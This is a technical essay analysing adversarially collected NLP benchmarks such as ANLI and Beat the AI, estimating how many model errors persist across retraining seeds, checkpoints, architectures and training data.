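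A score can fall below chance without any shared errors. Suppose each model assigns one of three labels to every item at random and then always gives that item the same label. Every item has q = 2/3 and the errors are independent, so a retrained copy scores 33.3%. But a member of a two-model ensemble scores 16.7% on its own test, and a member of a three-model ensemble scores 22.2%. In the example with q = 0.1 and q = 0.9, a member of a two-model ensemble scores 25%, even though a retrained copy gets half the items right.

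Members can also share many of their errors and still score above chance. With ten members, m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, each member scores about 41%, above the one third expected by chance but far below the 81% they would score if their errors were independent.

The right baseline for the hypothesis that writers found only independent errors is (1 − 1/K)(1 − m). Using it requires knowing the number of members, K, and the rate at which writers fooled them, m.

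Chance is still a useful reference for a held-out model, because its own errors did not select the items.

### What ANLI's 19.3% implies

Since K is unknown, we can only calculate a retrained copy's accuracy, 1 − e, for assumed values of K. The round 2 score of 19.3% gives 0.193 = (1 − 1/K)(1 − e). The copy's accuracy would be 0.193 × 3/2, or about 29%, if K = 3, and about 39% if K = 2.

The error correlation also depends on m, which should be the error rate on correctly labelled hypotheses, since only those were meant to reach the test. The published rates for round 2 are 8.1% for confirmed errors and 16.6% for all apparent errors, but both are shares of all hypotheses, including mislabelled ones. Nobody checked the hypotheses where the model's answer matched the label. If all of these unchecked labels were correct, m would be 8.8%. It would reach 16.6% only if about half of them were wrong.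 The table uses the two published rates as limits.

| Members (K) | Expected score with independent errors | Implied score of a retrained copy | Implied error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42–46% | 39% | 0.54–0.58 |
| 3 | 56–61% | 29% | 0.65–0.69 |
| 5 | 67–74% | 24% | 0.71–0.74 |
| 10 | 75–83% | 21% | 0.74–0.77 |

For every K in the table, independent errors would have produced a score of at least 42%, more than twice the observed 19.3%. This gap, not the comparison with 33.3%, shows that Nie and colleagues were right that their writers had found more than independent quirks. The comparison with 33.3% would have been misleading if the models had erred on most of the submissions. Round 3 was similar. With K = 3, its score of 20.4% implies that a retrained copy would score about 31%, with an error correlation of 0.63 to 0.67.

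These averages are compatible with many quirks. If the accepted items in round 2 were a mixture of items with q = 0.1 and q = 0.9, then with an ensemble of three, about a quarter of them would have q = 0.1. The in-loop score alone isn't enough to identify those items.

A high error correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because difficulty alone can produce one. If the models never err on three quarters of the submissions and guess independently on the remaining quarter, then m is one sixth, close to the 16.6% above, and every accepted item has q = 2/3. That gives an error correlation of 0.6 and, with three members, an in-loop score of 22.2%, just over two standard errors above the actual 19.3%. The same items are too hard for all of these models, but the models have no tendency toward any particular wrong answer. So with K = 3, the in-loop score cannot firmly rule out difficulty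 alone. The held-out RoBERTa scores of 24 to 25% on round 2 are better evidence against it, since guessing would have given those models about 33%.

The same held-out scores also give a rough estimate of K. A retrained copy starts from the opponents' checkpoint and is fine-tuned on the same data, so it should share at least as many of their errors as a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on other data, and score no higher. If K were 2, the copy would have to score 39%, well above the 25.4% scored by the RoBERTa model trained only on SNLI and MNLI. K = 3 is harder to exclude, because sampling error alone puts the copy's score anywhere from 25 to 33%. A score of exactly 25.4% would imply about four members. If the assumptions hold, the ensemble probably had at least three.

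### How far to trust these estimates

The calculation assumes that the 19.3% is one member's score or an average over members, not the score of a majority vote. This is likely, because the single model that Williams and colleagues chose to represent the round 2 ensemble did about as badly on the development items.

It also assumes that the team picked every member equally often, that each member always gave the same answer to the same item, and that the members' errors on a given item were independent. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Writers saw the models' predictions for weeks or months and may have learned tricks that worked on these particular members more often than on new copies. A retrained copy would then do better than the table suggests. Near-duplicate submissions also break the assumption, because some members would already have answered nearly the same item correctly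 before another one erred. The team also balanced the labels in the test set, which changes the mix of accepted items by an unknown amount.

Even if every assumption holds, the formulas describe averages over possible ensembles, and any particular set of three or five models can differ from the average. Littlewood and colleagues point out that when Knight and Leveson's programs were grouped in threes and decided by majority, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

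Littlewood and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could estimate how difficult a particular input is for software, because that would take many independently written programs. Fine-tuned language models are much easier to reproduce. A researcher can train a hundred copies with different seeds and run them all on an item. The fraction that get it wrong estimates q(x) directly, so the researcher doesn't need to know K or how the writers behaved.

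## Single-model quirks: what happens when the same model is retrained

A model's error on an item is a single-model quirk if most retrained copies of the model get that item right, which means that q(x) is below one half. The original model doesn't count as a copy.

It takes many retrained copies to tell whether an error on a single item is a quirk. If 60% of all possible copies would get an item wrong, there is a 17% chance that at most four out of ten do, which would make the error look like a quirk. With a hundred copies, the chance of such a mistake is below 2%. The average share of errors that vanish on retraining across a whole dataset, 1 − e in the earlier notation, is much easier to estimate.

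### Retraining question-answering models

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) ran this test on questions that people had written to fool a model, where each answer was a phrase in a passage. They made three collections, each against a single model: BERT-Large, RoBERTa-Large or BiDAF, an older network that is not a transformer. They had trained all three models on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each collection has 10,000 training, 1,000 development and 1,000 test questions. Three other people tried to answer each development and test question, and the team dropped the question if none of them matched the writer's answer.

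They then trained each model ten more times on the same data with new random seeds, presumably from the same pretrained checkpoint for BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives the test results in percent, with averages over the ten copies.

| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers' success rate during collection | 59.4 | 47.1 | 44.0 |
| In-loop model, exact match | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| In-loop model, F1 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
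| Retrained copies, exact match | 11.6 | 18.9 | 16.1 |
| Retrained copies, F1 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 26.7 |

The copies of each model differed little in their overall scores, with standard deviations of about one point. The development sets gave similar results.

Exact match counts an answer as right only if it is the same as the writer's, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Under the acceptance rule, the model won if its F1 was above 40%. If the writer marks "New York" and the model answers "New York City", two of the model's three words are right and it includes both of the writer's words, so F1 is 80%. The model wins and the question is not accepted, although the answer is wrong under exact match.

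The in-loop model's exact match is therefore zero by construction. Exact match understates how many errors vanish after retraining, because a retrained copy can miss the exact answer and still give one that would have beaten the writer. Average F1 doesn't measure the share of errors that vanish either, because it includes credit for answers below the threshold, and the in-loop models scored 5 to 6% F1 without a single acceptable answer.

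Bartolo and colleagues did not estimate how often the retrained copies gave acceptable answers, but the exact-match and F1 scores together allow a rough estimate. It assumes that when a copy of BERT fails, its answers have an average F1 of 5.3%, as the in-loop model's did. The rest of the copy's 29.4% average F1 must then come from answers above the 40% threshold. These include the 18.9% that match exactly, and the others each have an F1 between 40 and 100%. The share of acceptable answers is then between 25 and 37% for BERT, 22 and 33% for RoBERTa, and 17 and 26% for BiDAF.

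Most errors therefore persist in a typical copy. If a copy's errors were independent of the in-loop model's, the copies would be right on about 53% of the questions for BERT, 56% for RoBERTa and 41% for BiDAF, the same shares the in-loop models got right during collection. The actual shares are well below these. BiDAF's errors disappear least often on retraining, but a weak model gets more questions wrong whatever its seed, so this doesn't show that BiDAF has fewer quirks.

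The share of errors that are quirks is less certain, because the published results are averages. If every question fooled 70% of BERT's retrained copies, about 30% of errors would disappear on any one retraining, yet none would be a quirk. If some questions instead fooled 10% of copies and the rest fooled 90%, quirks would make up between 19 and 34% of BERT's set. Under this second assumption, quirks are a minority of the errors for all three models, but there are enough of them to distort a test set.

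Bartolo and colleagues concluded that chance in training can substantially affect which questions writers collect, and suggested using ensembles to reduce dependence on one trained model. Requiring a second, retrained copy of BERT to fail as well would remove roughly a quarter to a third of the questions, whereas picking a model at random would not directly remove any.

The persistent errors need not come from a weakness, in the sense of a tendency toward a particular wrong answer. A question that is simply too hard would also fool nearly every copy of the model, because a guess at a phrase in a passage is almost never right, unlike a guess among three labels. But people could answer most of these questions. On the BERT test set, a randomly chosen checker scored 63.9% exact match and 76.9% F1 against the writers' answers.

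### Seeds matter more on unusual inputs

Retrained copies of a model behave very similarly on ordinary test items. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT checkpoint on MNLI 100 times, and every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8% on the development set. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the items. Since each copy was wrong on about 16% of items, a second copy can have been right on at most 22% of the items the first got wrong. All 100 copies were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 items, about a third of a typical copy's errors. The other errors depended to some degree on the seed.

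The same copies differed far more on HANS, a test that includes misleading sentence pairs, where the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66%, with a mean of 19%. When the second sentence changed the verb from passive to active but kept the same subject, as in "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", no copy got more than 4% right.

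A writer facing a copy that scores zero on swapped subjects couldn't tell these two kinds of failure apart, because both tricks would work every time. But the passive trick also works on all the other copies, while the best copy gets two thirds of the swapped pairs right. McCoy and colleagues wrote HANS from templates, with no model in the loop, so its results don't measure how often real writers find each kind of trick. They do show that a whole family of errors can appear or disappear depending on the seed, while the score on an ordinary test hardly changes.

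Writers of adversarial data move away from the kind of text the model was trained on. Stable answers on MNLI after retraining are therefore weak evidence that the same errors will recur on adversarial items.

The amount of training data may also affect how often retrained copies agree. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Pairs of copies gave the same answer to about 97% of items on QNLI, which has a large training set, but to only 72% on the SuperGLUE version of RTE, an inference task with a small one. Across all the tasks, consistency was only moderately correlated with training set size (0.41). The RoBERTa models that the ANLI writers tried to fool had about a million training items, so retrained copies of them would probably have been more consistent, at least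 on ordinary text.

A larger model can vary more than a smaller one when retrained. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-Base and BERT-Large on a small paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the error rate across runs was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-Base and 2.24 for BERT-Large.

### When every copy starts from one checkpoint

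Copies fine-tuned from the same checkpoint share any fault it has. For example, an item might fool 90% of the copies fine-tuned from one checkpoint, but only 20% of copies made from other checkpoints with the same architecture, text and pretraining recipe. An ensemble built from the first checkpoint would nearly always fail on that item, however many members it had. The error would come from one pretraining run, even though it looked like a fault of the architecture or the recipe. It would be a weakness of models that share that checkpoint, a much narrower class than "RoBERTa models" suggests.

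McCoy and colleagues suspected that their copies would have varied more if they had also repeated the pretraining. Sellam and colleagues could check this with their 25 BERT checkpoints by comparing pairs of models that shared a checkpoint with pairs that didn't. The two models in each pair always had different fine-tuning seeds.

| Items on which two models disagree | Same checkpoint | Different checkpoints |
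|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| HANS items that contradict the shortcut | 11.7% | 18.1% |

A new checkpoint raises disagreement by about 55% on both tests, but disagreement on the HANS items is higher to begin with. Accuracy on those items varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

The MNLI figures also give a rough idea of how many apparently shared errors are specific to one checkpoint. With accuracy at about 84%, at least four fifths of a model's errors on this ordinary test recur when only the fine-tuning seed changes. At least two thirds recur when the pretraining seed changes too, so that the two models share no random choices. Sharing a checkpoint makes errors look more general than they are, but it can't account for most of them.

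In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found that the checkpoint mattered even less in a large model. They pretrained BERT models of five sizes with ten seeds each, and fine-tuned every checkpoint five times. For BERT-Large, two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint disagreed on 8.6% of MNLI items, and two from different checkpoints disagreed on 10.1%. They also defined "instance accuracy", the probability that a model gets a given item right when the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds are both random. One minus instance accuracy is the wider version of q(x) needed to detect a fault of a single checkpoint.

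The checkpoint seems to matter more when someone selects items that a model gets wrong. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. They then used one reward model to choose the best of up to 64 candidate answers. This favors answers that the reward model overrates, much as adversarial collection favors items that a model gets wrong. Reward models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint tended to overrate the chosen answers too, while those from other pretraining runs scored them significantly lower. The gap remained in the larger models.

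Eisenstein and colleagues also compared ensembles of five models. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and both did better than a single model. But even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds kept some faults. For example, a summarizer trained against them learned to write summaries that were too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for quality.

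A small experiment suggests why a checkpoint can have this much influence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their seeds and ended with nearly the same loss. After fine-tuning on a new task, their accuracy on combinations of cities unlike those in the fine-tuning data ranged from 7% to 50%. For most of the models that they fine-tuned repeatedly, the fine-tuning seed affected accuracy much less than the pretraining seed did.

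Yang and Park then trained two poor models to imitate the internal representations of a good one, which raised the poor models' accuracy after fine-tuning to 27 and 28%. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs instead didn't help. The pretraining run had apparently determined how the model represents the cities, and ordinary fine-tuning didn't repair a bad representation. The setting is artificial, but copying representations had the same effect in two language models with 160 and 410 million parameters.

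### What is known about larger language models

Later work on generative models mostly measures how much their answers change with the seed, without first collecting items that fool them. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) includes ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two unstable runs of the largest model. Yet two runs' answers to science questions agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If four answer options are used equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer about 62% of the time.

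Small models may overstate how much a new random seed changes a retrained model. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Larger models grew more alike again late in training, but smaller ones never did. The models agreed less reliably on rare words, which fits the pattern of seeds mattering more on unusual inputs.

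Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied models with a billion parameters. They found that failure rates on individual adversarial prompts correlated at 0.984 between models sharing a pretraining run, 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models from runs on different data. The pretraining run mattered much more here than in the BERT studies. One possible reason is that the second seed in these models changed only the order of the later training data, whereas fine-tuning BERT also adds a randomly initialized layer.

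Other recent studies report only total scores. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in benchmark accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with eight seeds, even when the order of the data was fixed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that scores from fine-tuning runs differing only in their seed varied about twice as much as expected from sampling error on a 1,000-item test. Neither result shows which errors disappear when a model is retrained, since two models can have the same score and fail on different items.

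Nobody appears to have repeated Bartolo and colleagues' experiment on a large language model, which would mean collecting items that fool the model, retraining it with a new seed and counting the errors that remain. Cost is one obstacle. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several fine-tuning seeds are rare because each run is expensive, and repeating the pretraining costs far more. Chang and colleagues cite a set of ten 7-billion-parameter runs that took about 15,000 GPU-hours each. According to van der Wal and colleagues, the checkpoints from those runs are not public.

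A language model that samples its answers at random can fail a question once and succeed when asked again. Researchers would therefore have to ask the original model and every retrained copy each question many times before they could attribute an error's disappearance to the training seed.

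## What the models of a class have in common

Retraining shows how many of a model's errors persist, but not what causes the persistent ones. The members of each ANLI ensemble had the same architecture, fine-tuning data and training settings, and presumably the same checkpoint, and therefore the same pretraining text and task. Any one of these factors, or a combination of them, could explain an error that every member makes. The "model class" that Nie and colleagues blamed could therefore be all transformers, or only models fine-tuned from one RoBERTa-Large checkpoint on one mixture of data.

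The remedy for a shared weakness depends on its cause. If the weakness comes from the fine-tuning data, other architectures trained on that data should fail too, and better data should help all of them. If it comes from one checkpoint, a new pretraining run would probably remove it. If it comes from the architecture, neither change would help.

Finding the cause means changing one factor while keeping the others fixed, which is hard to do with published models:

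| Models compared | Architecture | Checkpoint | Pretraining text | Pretraining task | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two members of one ANLI ensemble | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned on two datasets | Same | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| RoBERTa-Large and RoBERTa-Base | Same design, different size | Different | Same | Same | Can be the same |
| RoBERTa-Large and BERT-Large | Nearly the same | Different | Overlapping | Overlapping | Can be the same |
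| RoBERTa-Large and XLNet-Large | Different | Different | Overlapping | Different | Can be the same |

Only the fine-tuning data can vary on its own. Replacing RoBERTa with XLNet changes four factors at once.

### BERT and RoBERTa share an architecture

Liu, Ott and colleagues deliberately kept BERT's architecture when they developed RoBERTa, so a difference between the two models should not be treated as an effect of architecture. The one structural difference is the vocabulary, which has about 50,000 word pieces in RoBERTa instead of 30,000. This adds some 20 million parameters to the large model and changes how RoBERTa splits rare words.

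The training of BERT and RoBERTa differs much more. Besides BERT's 16GB of books and Wikipedia, RoBERTa was trained on 76GB of news, 38GB of web pages and 31GB of stories. Its training also used batches of about 8,000 sequences instead of 256, and hid a new selection of words each time a passage came up. In small-scale tests, the new way of hiding words changed the MNLI score from 84.3 to 84.0, and dropping BERT's next-sentence task and packing the text differently raised it from 84.0 to 84.7. These effects are tiny, but a change in training can alter which items a model gets wrong even if its score barely changes.

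If RoBERTa fails on items that BERT gets right, the likely causes are the pretraining text, the pretraining recipe, the vocabulary or random variation between pretraining runs. Nie and colleagues suspected the pretraining text, which is plausible, but their comparison cannot distinguish its effect from those of the other three.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

There is a simple test for whether a weakness comes from the fine-tuning data. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, take a model that does well on its original test and badly on a challenge test, and train it a little further on a few challenge items. They distinguish three outcomes:

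- The model now does well on both tests. The original training data probably lacked variety, and the model could handle the challenge items once it had seen some.
- Neither score changes. The weakness probably belongs to the model, which cannot adapt even after some exposure.
- The score on the original test falls. The two datasets probably conflict in some way, for example because one has giveaway patterns that the other lacks.

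The researchers fine-tuned two inference models, ESIM and a decomposable attention model, on small numbers of challenge examples. Neither is a pretrained transformer. One challenge set added the words "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which misled models that associate negation with contradiction. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, ESIM closed over 90% of the gap between its original and challenge scores on this set. It did equally well on a set that added "and true is true". Neither model improved much on spelling errors, even when the researchers gave ESIM a component that reads individual characters.

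The third outcome appeared on a set of numerical problems. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples but lost accuracy on its original test. It probably did not learn arithmetic from so few examples. About 35% of the hypotheses in that set contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. Three simple rules of this kind are enough to score over 80%.

A model can therefore learn to do well on a challenge set without acquiring the skill the set was meant to test. To check whether the skill carries over to new sentences, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, generated items for one type of inference and controlled how the training and test items differed. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) used 100 to 300 examples to inoculate RoBERTa-Large models that reason about tables. The models then scored better on the altered tables but worse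 on the original tests.

### What training on ANLI removed

RoBERTa scored 19.3% on round 2 as the in-loop model, and 44.3% after Nie and colleagues added the round 2 training set. This looks like a weakness of the fine-tuning data. However, the new data may have contributed only 15 to 20 of the 25 points, because the earlier estimates for ensembles of three to five members suggest that a retrained copy would have scored 24 to 29% without any new data.

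The round 2 training set, with 45,460 items, is also much larger than an inoculation set. After training on it, the model still scored only 44.3%, compared with about 91% on MNLI. Its SNLI and MNLI scores did not fall, but its training data still included both datasets.

The content of the training data mattered, not just its quantity. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues replaced half of a training set drawn from SNLI and MNLI with the same number of ANLI items, and RoBERTa's score on the round 2 development set rose from 26.1% to 42.9%.

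Some of the gain probably came from learning how ANLI's writers phrase things, and the hypothesis-only models give a rough estimate of how much. The table compares training on only SNLI and MNLI with training on those two plus FEVER and all of ANLI.

| Gain in test accuracy, in points | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 26.2 | 23.5 | 22.3 |
| Hypothesis-only model | 16.6 | 16.9 | 10.6 |
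| Difference | 9.6 | 6.6 | 11.7 |

On round 2, a model could get about 70% of the gain without reading the context. The remaining 6.6 points have a standard error of about three, so they are only modest evidence that RoBERTa got better at relating the context to the hypothesis. The difference is larger in round 3, but it depends on the low test score of 22.1%, which did not recur on the development set. Subtracting the hypothesis-only gain from the full gain is also crude, because the full model may not use the same cues as the hypothesis-only model.

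Trained only on ANLI, RoBERTa scored 86.3% on MNLI, against 51.9% for a hypothesis-only model with the same training. On round 2 of ANLI, the two models scored 43.3% and 42.6%. RoBERTa therefore learned a good deal about ordinary inference from ANLI, and it can use the context on MNLI, but reading the context brought almost no benefit on the items that had fooled RoBERTa. This part of the weakness remained after training on about 163,000 items, which by the logic of inoculation suggests that it lies in the model rather than in its training data.

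For a pretrained model, though, "the model" includes its checkpoint. ESIM learned the inference task from its fine-tuning data, so any weakness that remains after inoculation is probably due to its design. RoBERTa's remaining weakness could come from its architecture, its pretraining text, its pretraining task or a single unlucky run. Inoculation separates the effect of the fine-tuning data from these other causes but doesn't distinguish among them.

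On an independent test, the numerical problems described above, RoBERTa scored 62.1% before training on ANLI and 80.6% after it. This gain may not reflect a real improvement, because three simple rules can also score over 80% on that test, and Nie and colleagues had tuned their models on its development set. RoBERTa's score on antonyms rose less, from 81.6% to 85.9%, and its scores on added negations and spelling errors hardly changed.

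### The kinds of inference that fooled each opponent

If training on one round repairs a particular weakness, writers in the next round should find fewer items that exploit it. Williams and colleagues collected the labels needed to check this. One linguist spent several hundred hours labelling all 3,200 development items by the kinds of inference they require. A second expert labelled 200 of them and agreed with 92% of the linguist's decisions about the broad types of inference.

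One numerical item has a context about *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film. The hypothesis, written in 2019, was "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." This is true if the title refers to both films, but the model labeled it a contradiction.

The table shows the share of items in each round that involve each type. An item can have several types, so the shares for a round add up to more than 100%. The last two columns give the mean probability that each of two RoBERTa-Large models assigned to the correct label on round 2 items. One model is a member of the round 2 ensemble, and the other is a round 3 opponent, which had also trained on round 2 data.

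| Type of inference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 2 model | Round 3 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical: dates, ages, counting | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Basic: negation, comparison, word meaning | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Reference: pronouns, names, family ties | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Tricky: word order, implied meaning, wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% | 0.16 | 0.44 |
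| Reasoning: outside facts, plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% | 0.19 | 0.45 |

The share of numerical items halved between rounds 1 and 3, and the change in source texts explains this better than improvement in the models does. Williams and colleagues suggest that the small drop in round 2 may reflect a model that had learned from round 1. But numbers and dates are common in the opening lines of Wikipedia articles, and 39.7% of the Wikipedia items are numerical, compared with 17.2% for news and 3.5% for fiction. Only 200 of the 1,200 development items in round 3 use Wikipedia. The published shares imply that about 40% of those 200 are numerical, the same as in round 1. With so few items, the true share could be several points higher or lower, but there is no sign of a fall.

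Numerical tricks worked less often over time. Based on their share and the rate of verified errors, numerical items that fooled the model made up about 7.5% of all hypotheses in round 1, 3.1% in round 2, and 2.8% in the Wikipedia part of round 3. Other types of successful trick became rarer at about the same rate, so training on the earlier rounds doesn't seem to have fixed numerical reasoning in particular.

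Yet the round 3 model improved most on the numerical items of round 2, from 0.19 to 0.50. It may have learned the numerical patterns that the round 2 writers used, while the round 3 writers found others. The comparison also exaggerates the improvement for every type, because the round 2 items were selected for having fooled the round 2 ensemble.

In rounds 1 and 2, which both used Wikipedia, the writers fooled BERT and RoBERTa with much the same mix of inferences, except that the basic type became more common. But the categories are broad, so two models can both fail on dates without failing on the same items. The mix also partly reflects what people like to write about a Wikipedia article.

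### Which models give the same answers

Williams and colleagues also measured how similarly different models answer the development items. They represented each answer as three numbers, with a 1 for the chosen label and a 0 for the others, and computed the correlation between each pair of models. These values are easier to interpret as rates of agreement. If two models give the same label to a share *a* of the items, the covariance of their numbers is a/3 − 1/9 and the variance of each is 2/9, so the correlation is

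r = (3a − 1)/2.

The correlation of 0.70 between the two RoBERTa-Large models therefore means they agreed on 80% of the items. If the round 2 and round 3 models' accuracies were close to their scores on the three tests combined (35.8% and 43.7%), the round 3 model also missed at least 78% of the items the round 2 model got wrong. RoBERTa-Base and a distilled version, a smaller network trained to imitate it, had a correlation of 0.65, or 77% agreement.

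BERT-Base and ALBERT, which have similar designs but separate checkpoints, also had a correlation of 0.70, so such high agreement doesn't require a shared checkpoint. BERT-Base and its distilled version agreed much less, even though the two are related.

Williams and colleagues found one larger cluster of transformers, consisting of distilBERT, two sizes of XLNet, XLM, and BART. Every pair in it had a correlation above 0.50, so the two models agreed on at least two thirds of the items. Williams and colleagues concluded that different models make similar mistakes. This would be a striking result for the question of whether a class of models shares weaknesses, because the cluster spans several architectures and checkpoints.

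Until someone repeats the measurement, the cluster is poor evidence that architectures share their errors, because the scores of its models are doubtful. Their answers correlated negatively with the correct labels, which by the formula means an accuracy below one third. Yet XLNet had scored 55.1% on the three tests combined when Nie and colleagues trained it on the same datasets, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.33. DistilBERT gave the correct label a mean probability of only 0.21 to 0.25, depending on the type of inference, although its training data included all three rounds. A mix-up in the order of the labels could produce this pattern, since models with the same mix-up would agree with each other and score below chance. Faulty training is another possible explanation.

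A filtering experiment gives better evidence about checkpoints. Phang, Chen and colleagues used each of 18 pretrained models to filter four existing test sets with AFLite (*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, 2021). For each model, they fine-tuned it on a small part of the training data, fitted many weak classifiers to its internal representations, and removed the test items that these classifiers usually got right. They then tested separately fine-tuned versions of all 18 models on the remaining items.

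Filtering with a strong model made the test harder for every model. On MNLI, where most models score between 80 and 90%, none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model. But the items were hardest for models that shared the filter's checkpoint. None of these models rose in the ranking of the 18 models, and nearly all fell several places, except the weakest, which were already at the bottom.

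Most of the difficulty was therefore common to all the models, but those that shared a checkpoint with the filter had some extra difficulty. They were fine-tuned separately from the filter, so the extra difficulty must come from something fixed before fine-tuning. This could be the architecture, the pretraining text or the particular pretraining run, because models with the same checkpoint share all three. Human writers may also find different weaknesses from AFLite, which selects existing items automatically.

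### Do different architectures err differently?

One way to test whether models make the same mistakes is to let them vote, since voting helps only if their mistakes differ. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, compared an ensemble of BERT-Large, XLNet-Large and RoBERTa-Large with an ensemble of three RoBERTa-Large models. They trained every model on about 1.35 million inference items, including ANLI.

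| Accuracy in percent | One RoBERTa | Three RoBERTas | Mixed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 79.6 | 77.5 | 80.1 |
| ANLI | 55.5 | 55.7 | 54.8 |
| MNLI | 90.4 | 90.6 | 90.2 |

Averaged over a range of adversarial tests, the mixed ensemble of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa scored 83.0%, and the ensemble of three RoBERTas scored 82.8%. The similar scores are weak evidence that different architectures make different mistakes, because BERT and XLNet are weaker models than RoBERTa. When trained on MNLI alone, BERT scored 70.4% on HANS, XLNet 76.7% and RoBERTa 80.0%. If BERT and XLNet had made all of RoBERTa's mistakes and more, adding them could only have lowered the ensemble's score.

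The mixed ensemble's clearest advantage, on HANS, is not very convincing. HANS scores vary greatly with the random seed, as McCoy and colleagues found with their hundred copies of BERT, and Liu, Zheng and colleagues seem to have run each ensemble only once. Three RoBERTas did worse than one, which also suggests that chance played a large part. On ANLI, the difference between the ensembles is smaller than the standard error of either score. Even a solid advantage would not show that differences in architecture caused it, because the members of the mixed ensemble also differ in pretraining text and task.

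Research on image recognition has come closer to separating the factors. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 models, mostly of similar accuracy, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and counted how often only one of two models was right. This happened least when the models differed only in their random seed, and increasingly often when they differed in training settings, architecture, training objective or dataset, in that order. Combining a standard model that scored 76.5% with a very differently trained one that scored 75.5% raised accuracy to 83.4%.

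*Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) changed one factor at a time and found that a new architecture altered a model's errors about as little as random variation in the hardware. This was because many of the images were either easy or hard for nearly every model. In a group of 11 very different models, at least ten were right on 46% of the images and at least ten were wrong on another 11.5%. With these images removed, the models differed much more, and some pairs erred almost independently.

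Adversarial data collection also removes most of the easy items, since the in-loop model has to get each item wrong. An adversarial test should therefore reveal differences between model classes that a test like MNLI hides, unless it consists largely of items that no model can answer.

For image models, training data seems to affect how similar two models' errors are more than architecture does. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reports that models with the same architecture but very different training images had less similar errors than models with different architectures trained on the same images. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), the two models with the most similar errors came from different architecture families. These image models mostly learned from a single labelled dataset, however, so the results do not show whether pretraining text or fine-tuning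 data would matter more for RoBERTa. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* links shared errors to a shared developer, but this doesn't separate the effects of architecture and data either, because models from one developer usually share much of their data too.

### A crossed design

Researchers would have to train models in every combination of the factors to separate their effects. A small version of this experiment would use two architectures, two pretraining corpora and two fine-tuning datasets, with the pretraining task and vocabulary held fixed. Each architecture would need several pretraining runs on each corpus, so that researchers don't mistake random variation between runs for an effect of the architecture.

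Writers would then create items against models of one combination, such as architecture A with text 1, and the researchers would test all the other models on these items. Suppose new pretraining runs of the same combination err on 70% of the items. If models with architecture A and text 2 err on 68%, and those with architecture B and text 1 err on 40%, the weakness depends on the architecture. If the last two figures are reversed, it depends on the text. If both are near 40%, it depends on the combination, and "RoBERTa models" might be the right name for the class after all. The researchers could test the effect of the fine-tuning data in the same way.

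The researchers would need items written against architecture B as well as architecture A, because B may simply be better at the task. If models of each architecture do worse on the items that fooled their own architecture, neither the general strength of the models nor the general difficulty of the items can explain the result.

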